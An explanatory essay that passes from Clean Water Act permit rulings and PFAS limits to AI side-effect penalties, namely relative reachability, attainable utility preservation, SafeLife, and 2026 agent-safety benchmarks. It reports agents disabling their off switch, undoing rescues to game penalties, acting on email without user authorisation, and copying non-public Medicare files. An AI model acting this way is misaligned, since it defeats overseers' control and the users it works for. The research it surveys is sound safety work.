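California has also read the ruling narrowly. According to Mondaq's *WOTUS Snapshots*, lawyers for the state's water board advised that the ruling does not apply to stormwater permits or to permits under the state's own water law. The exception for state-law permits makes sense, because the Supreme Court was interpreting a federal statute. The exception for stormwater permits is harder to defend when they are issued under that same statute.

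EPA has started to replace conditions on the quality of the receiving water with conditions on the discharge. Its 2022 general permit for construction sites requires builders to control discharges "as necessary to meet applicable water quality standards". National Law Review's *EPA Proposes 2027 Construction General Permit for Public Comment* reports that EPA proposes to drop this requirement from the 2027 version. (The article comes from the law firm that represented San Francisco.) The proposed conditions concern things a builder can see in the discharge, such as floating, settled or suspended solids, and seeing them could trigger corrective action. A builder can check for these on the day, but the check will not detect a dissolved poison.

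Regulators still have to translate vague standards into limits. In August 2026, EPA's appeals board sent back a sewage permit for Manchester, New Hampshire, over PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. National Law Review's *There Is "Reasonable Potential" to See PFAS in Your Next NPDES Permit* explains that EPA's regional office had refused to assess PFAS because no approved numerical standard existed. The board held that the office had to assess them against the state's general ban on toxic substances that harm people or wildlife or build up in fish. If the office finds a problem, the regulations offer three ways to set a limit, one of which is to cap a related substance as an indicator.

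Alito described this division of labour, in which the standard states the public's goal and the regulator must turn it into terms for an individual discharger. Writing those terms takes a lot of work. *Supreme Court Misses the Reality of EPA Clean Water Act Permits*, a Bloomberg Law opinion piece, warns that permits may become less protective because regulators cannot draft specific enough conditions for every one.

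The ruling probably leaves toxicity limits at the pipe intact. The opinion does not mention them, and EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Whole Effluent Toxicity Permit Writers’ Manual* (2024) came out eight months before it. The majority prohibited terms that make the permit holder responsible for the quality of the receiving water, but it accepted numerical caps on chemicals in the discharge. A discharger might quote Alito's objection to terms that state a result and leave the holder to work out what to do. Toxicity limits do that, but so do the caps the majority accepted. A term that banned toxicity in the river would therefore be much more vulnerable to challenge than a limit of 5 chronic units in the effluent.

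Even at the pipe, the limit is meaningful only because the laboratory keeps a control group in clean water, which shows how the test animals would have fared without the effluent. Researchers who want to limit what an AI agent changes have no such control group, so they must choose what to compare the agent's effects with.

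## Side-effect penalties: limiting what an AI agent changes

Since the late 2010s, some AI researchers have tried to restrain agents by penalizing them according to how much they change in the world beyond their task. Designers then don't have to list the changes they would object to.

The standard example is a robot that has to cross a room as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. If its designers reward only speed, it will walk into the vase. They could add a penalty for breaking vases, but that wouldn't protect a laptop in the next room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, pair this example with a robot that has to make an omelette. That robot must break eggs, so a ban on irreversible changes would stop it from doing its job.

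They therefore use a price instead of a ban. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent receives

$$\text{task reward} - \text{weight} \times \text{deviation from a baseline}$$

The baseline is the state of the world that the designers compare with the actual one. The robot goes round the vase because the penalty for breaking it outweighs the little time it would save. It still breaks eggs to make an omelette, since the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking them.

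### Counting the states an agent can still reach

To set the penalty, the designers need a measure of how much the agent has changed the world. A simple one is whether the agent could still return the world to the baseline. This measure gives any irreversible act the maximum penalty, so a robot that has broken one vase can break more without any further penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem with a robot that had to push a box out of its way. On the short route, it pushed the box into a corner, where the box got stuck permanently. On a slightly longer route, it pushed the box somewhere it could be moved again. The robot couldn't restore the exact starting position in either case because it ended up on the other side of the box, so both routes carried the same penalty and the robot took the short one.

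Their own measure, relative reachability, counts how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of its reach:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Here *s*ₜ is the current state, *s*′ₜ is the baseline, and *R*(*x*; *s*) is how easily the agent could get from *x* to *s*. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. The formula averages the loss of reachability compared with the baseline across all possible states, counting any gain as zero.

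Suppose the robot can stand in ten places and the vase is either intact or broken, which makes 20 states. With the vase intact, the robot can reach all 20. After breaking it, the robot can reach only the ten in which it is broken, so the penalty is 10/20 = 0.5. Walking round the vase incurs no penalty. The box in the corner also incurs a larger penalty than the box in the open, because the robot loses access to more states.

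The drawback of the exact measure is the amount of computation. It requires calculating how reachable each state is from every other, which is a million pairs for only 1,000 states. Krakovna and colleagues say it isn't practical for anything more complex than small grids.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with goals. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't have to pursue. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each goal if it took the action and then switched to that goal. It makes the same estimates for doing nothing. The penalty is the average difference:

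$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the value the agent could attain on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, ∅ means doing nothing, and *n* is the number of auxiliary goals. This version comes from *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020). The 2019 version adds up the differences and divides by the total value after doing nothing, so the units don't affect the penalty.

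The vase example can be worked through with two auxiliary goals and made-up numbers. The first goal might be to reach a charging point, which is slightly further away on the longer route. The second goal requires an intact vase.

| | Do nothing | Break the vase | Walk round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable value, goal 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Attainable value, goal 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Penalty | 0 | (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25 | (0.05 + 0)/2 = 0.025 |
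| Task reward | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Reward minus penalty (weight 1) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

Without the penalty the robot breaks the vase, by 1.0 to 0.9. With it, the robot walks round, by 0.875 to 0.75.

The result depends on both the penalty's weight and the reward. With a weight below about 0.44, the robot goes back to breaking the vase, and above 36 it does best by standing still. If the designers raised the reward for the short route above 1.125, the robot would break the vase despite the penalty. Unlike a permit, which forbids whatever it doesn't authorise, the penalty allows any action if the reward is high enough.

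The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that someone is about to switch off will soon be unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can attain, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed in a small test that agents with a losses-only penalty disabled the switch when the baseline was a world in which they had never acted, and that agents penalised for any change left it alone. They also point out that penalising gains can hinder improvements people want.

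### Compared with what?

An agent's designers have to imagine or simulate their baseline, and each of the three usual choices leads to a different mistake.

The easiest baseline to record is the world as it was when the agent started. But the world also changes without the agent. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. This can't be undone, and the penalty applies no matter who ate the sushi. Agents with this baseline therefore took the dish off the belt, under both the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties.

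A second choice is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. This choice causes problems when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and keeps adding to the agent's penalty. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Relative reachability avoided this mistake when it counted only permanent losses, because moving the vase then brought no penalty for the agent to undo.

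Turner and colleagues introduced a third baseline in 2019, the world as it would be if the agent did nothing at this one step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase doesn't break until a later step, when it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the agent is never penalized for the damage.

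The usual fix is to project both worlds forward with the agent idle and compare the results. This catches the vase on the belt, but it creates another problem, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) illustrate in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and in the projection the wind blows in and knocks over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterward does not reduce the penalty. So a baseline that stops the agent from undoing its work also removes its reason to clean up after itself. Lindner and colleagues conclude that researchers still need a baseline that distinguishes undoing the work from cleaning up its side effects.

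Doing nothing isn't always safe either. A car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving the car could spill coffee over the seats without a penalty, since the crash in the do-nothing baseline would have spilled it anyway. A safer baseline for a car is to keep following the road, but someone has to define a safe baseline for each kind of work.

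Finally, in some environments any action changes almost everything. If an agent's movements alter next month's weather, every action appears to have a huge effect compared with doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing how likely various outcomes are with and without the agent, instead of comparing two particular sequences of events.

### Many small effects

A limit applied to each step separately has the same weakness as a permit that covers one job at a time. If a rule blocks any action with a penalty above 0.03, an agent can take 20 actions that each lower its average attainable value by 0.025, pass every check, and lower that value by 0.5 in total.

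A penalty works better than a cap here because it applies to all 20 steps. But the agent will still take them if each earns enough reward, and the penalty for later harm can shrink. Under the simplest version of relative reachability, breaking the first vase in a room full of them puts half of all possible states out of reach. Breaking the second removes half of what is left, a quarter of the total. If each action is compared with doing nothing at that step, the penalties are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the penalty for the tenth vase is less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more heavily, which might help, but people would then have to say which states matter.

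The designers could instead set a budget for the whole run. With a budget of 0.1, the agent in the first example would have to stop after four steps. In a world that changes only when the agent acts, a running total is safe because the individual changes always add up to at least the overall change. A guard that adds up an assistant's disclosures relies on the same idea.

The running total is too strict when an agent opens a door and closes it again, because it penalizes both actions. The designers could instead penalize the net change over the run, so that closing the door cancels the penalty for opening it. But then the agent can also cancel the penalty for rescuing the vase by putting it back on the belt. If the net change is measured only at the end of the run, the measurement also comes too late to prevent any damage.

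Lindner and colleagues point out that a weight and a budget are closely related, because a given weight makes the agent behave as if it had some fixed limit. But the designers don't know which limit they have chosen, and they usually find the weight by trial and error. They often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm.

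### From small grids to SafeLife

The first experiments used worlds with a few dozen states. Turner and colleagues' 2019 paper used five such worlds to test whether an agent would push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet that was on its way to someone. The full method passed all five tests. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests, which Turner and colleagues attributed to its baseline and to its penalizing only losses. They expected it to pass if it used their choices on both points.

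For each auxiliary goal in these tests, a computer assigned every state a random value between 0 and 1, without regard to crates or people. The default was 30 such goals, but five were enough in the test with the crate.

However, these worlds were very simple, and the agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its surroundings. Another version, which learned without a model, disabled the off switch.

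*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three live neighbours, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three. An agent moves around the grid and earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns earn no points, but they are fragile, and one careless move can set off a long chain of changes. After each run, SafeLife compares where the green cells are with where they would have been if the agent had never acted.

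Agents that Wainwright and Eckersley trained without a penalty did a lot of damage. The researchers then added a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, which reduced the damage somewhat in still worlds. But in the removal task with spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random, the penalty raised disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, where chance alone produces about 0.1. The agents were destroying the new cells to return the grid to its starting state, much as the agents in the sushi test had removed the dish.

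Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife in 2020. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress the resulting images into a single number, which became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue that goal, then trained on its real task with the penalty. The researchers compared it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without the penalty.

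| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | slightly higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

These are good results for a method that never learns that green cells matter. The last row is the most impressive, because the starting-state penalty usually earned no reward there. But in two of the still worlds, the starting-state penalty did less damage than attainable utility preservation, though it also earned less reward. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training. They were surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, and could not fully explain why. When the penalty's weight was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

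### Do random goals replace the list?

Defenders of the method can fairly point out that nobody told the SafeLife agent about green cells or the agents in the small grids about crates. The method probably works without this information because very different goals depend on the same things. A broken machine hinders almost anything one might want to do in a factory, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals also protects much of what its owners care about. The method therefore goes further than the hot-work category, which still names the hazard.

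The choice of goals still matters. In the vase example without the second goal, breaking the vase carries no penalty and walking round it carries a penalty of 0.05. The robot therefore breaks the vase, which scores 1.0, compared with 0.85 for walking round it. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder auxiliary goal, a random formula applied to a shrunken image of the screen. It halved the side effects in the task with spawners but reduced them little in the others.

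Random goals can also involve only what the agent's description of the world includes. In a small grid, the designer has already chosen to record the crate's position and nothing else about it. At Castleford, the temperature gauge on the still measured the air above the sludge. An agent that knew the still only through that gauge could have protected a thousand random goals without detecting how hot the sludge was.

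Even with a full description, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too. The designers could add goals that reflect which kinds of waste people mind, but they would then be listing harms again.

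Some of the worst things an agent can do barely change the world. The agent that copied non-public files from the Medicare portal left the files where they were. It could still reach every state it could reach before, so relative reachability would have given it no penalty. An attainable utility penalty might have counted the copying, but only if one of the auxiliary goals depended on having the data.

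So a side-effect penalty needs no list of forbidden acts, and for physical damage it also needs a much shorter list of things to protect. The designers still choose the description, the goals and the baseline, and those choices determine which harms count. These choices are broader than naming each fragile object, and a designer can probably make them well for a warehouse robot. It is much less clear that anyone knows how to make them well for an agent that handles other people's information.

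### Penalties for language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes the recent system most similar to attainable utility preservation. It replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, usually smaller language models, that each score a proposed action. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious alternative. The system subtracts the weighted penalty from the main agent's preference to decide which action goes ahead.

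The system also sets its own weight. Suppose the operator will accept violations in 10% of steps. The weight rises by 0.09 after each violation and falls by 0.01 after each clean step, so nine clean steps cancel out one violation. If violations occur in more than 10% of steps, the weight keeps climbing until the agent always chooses the cautious alternative. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate therefore settles at or below the target, as long as the cautious alternative is always safe and someone reports each violation.

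They tested this in text adventure games with moral choices. In one game, an agent without the penalty committed violations in 21.5% of steps. With the penalty and a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. An agent that always took the safest option scored 35. The system also came close to its targets when tested on real software repairs, but the agent completed far fewer repairs than it did without the penalty.

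This method still depends on a list, however. Each overseer in the games had a named concern, such as honesty or fairness. The games had no option to do nothing, so the cautious alternative was the option with the fewest violations, as counted by a model using the benchmark's 13 categories. Overman and Bayati also say that their method suits frequent, moderate harms better than rare catastrophes. A 1% violation rate is still dangerous if one violation can destroy the plant.

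Other researchers have measured side effects in office work without trying to set penalties for them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 simulated tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent changed or sent something the user had not authorised. This happened in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

Much of this came from ambiguous requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but the thread contains two messages with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means. Agents acted without asking in 38.8% of runs across the ambiguous tasks. In the other tasks, they overstepped in 8.4% of runs.

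This benchmark shows why, in an office, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether an agent should have made it. Forwarding the wrong email changes the world about as much as forwarding the right one. The scoring program therefore compares each change, regardless of its size, with an explicit list of changes the user has authorised. The researchers had to write that list for every task, and they describe it as a default that others can inspect and dispute.

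### Predicting the result before the act

All these penalties depend on the agent predicting what its actions will do. A penalty can't stop the robot from breaking the vase unless the robot predicts that its next step will break it. In the small grids, the designers gave the agent a perfect model. In SafeLife, the agent learned from millions of steps, and Turner and colleagues warn that it could still make serious mistakes while learning.

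Several systems from 2026 use a language model to make the forecast. *SafePred* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a computer. It predicts the consequences of each proposed action and allows the action only if those consequences look acceptable. *SeerGuard* (2026) describes a similar system for agents that use a phone. That system also screens the user's instructions.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such forecasts help. They ran four language models on digital workflows and simulated household tasks under three conditions: no forecasts, forecasts as optional advice, and forecasts that could block an action and make the agent revise it.

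On the digital workflows, blocking raised all four models' safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but one model's task completion score fell by 8.4 points. On the household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for one model and fell for the other three. Advice alone made two models safer and two less safe on the digital workflows. Blocking used about 6.3 times as much text processing per task on the workflows and 3.2 times as much on the household tasks.

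The forecasts were weakest where a permit issuer would need them most. They became less reliable the further ahead they reached. Most actions are harmless and easy to label correctly, so models that missed many of the risky cases still had good overall accuracy. Some of the safety gains remained when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and reconsider, whether or not the forecast is right.

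Forecasts are also less reliable when an agent uses them to choose among many actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that errors build up over imagined steps and that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. An agent that looks for the plan with the smallest predicted side effects may well choose one whose side effects the model has missed. An inventive agent is more likely to do this because it considers plans unlike anything in the model's training data.

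The forecast doesn't always have to be detailed. If an action is easy to undo, a wrong forecast does little harm, so a guard could concentrate on actions that are hard to undo. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces this idea from relative reachability to a recent guard called POLAR, which blocks tool calls that are hard to reverse. Such a guard would allow an agent to move a file to a recycle bin but not to send an email. For common tools, someone can work out in advance which actions are reversible. But an agent that writes its own programs can combine reversible steps into something nobody can undo, and the guard would again have to predict the result.

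Trying an action out in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no damage, removes much of the guesswork. Zhao and colleagues also gave agents predictions that had been checked this way. The predictions were right about the action they covered, but the agents still broke safety rules later in the run.
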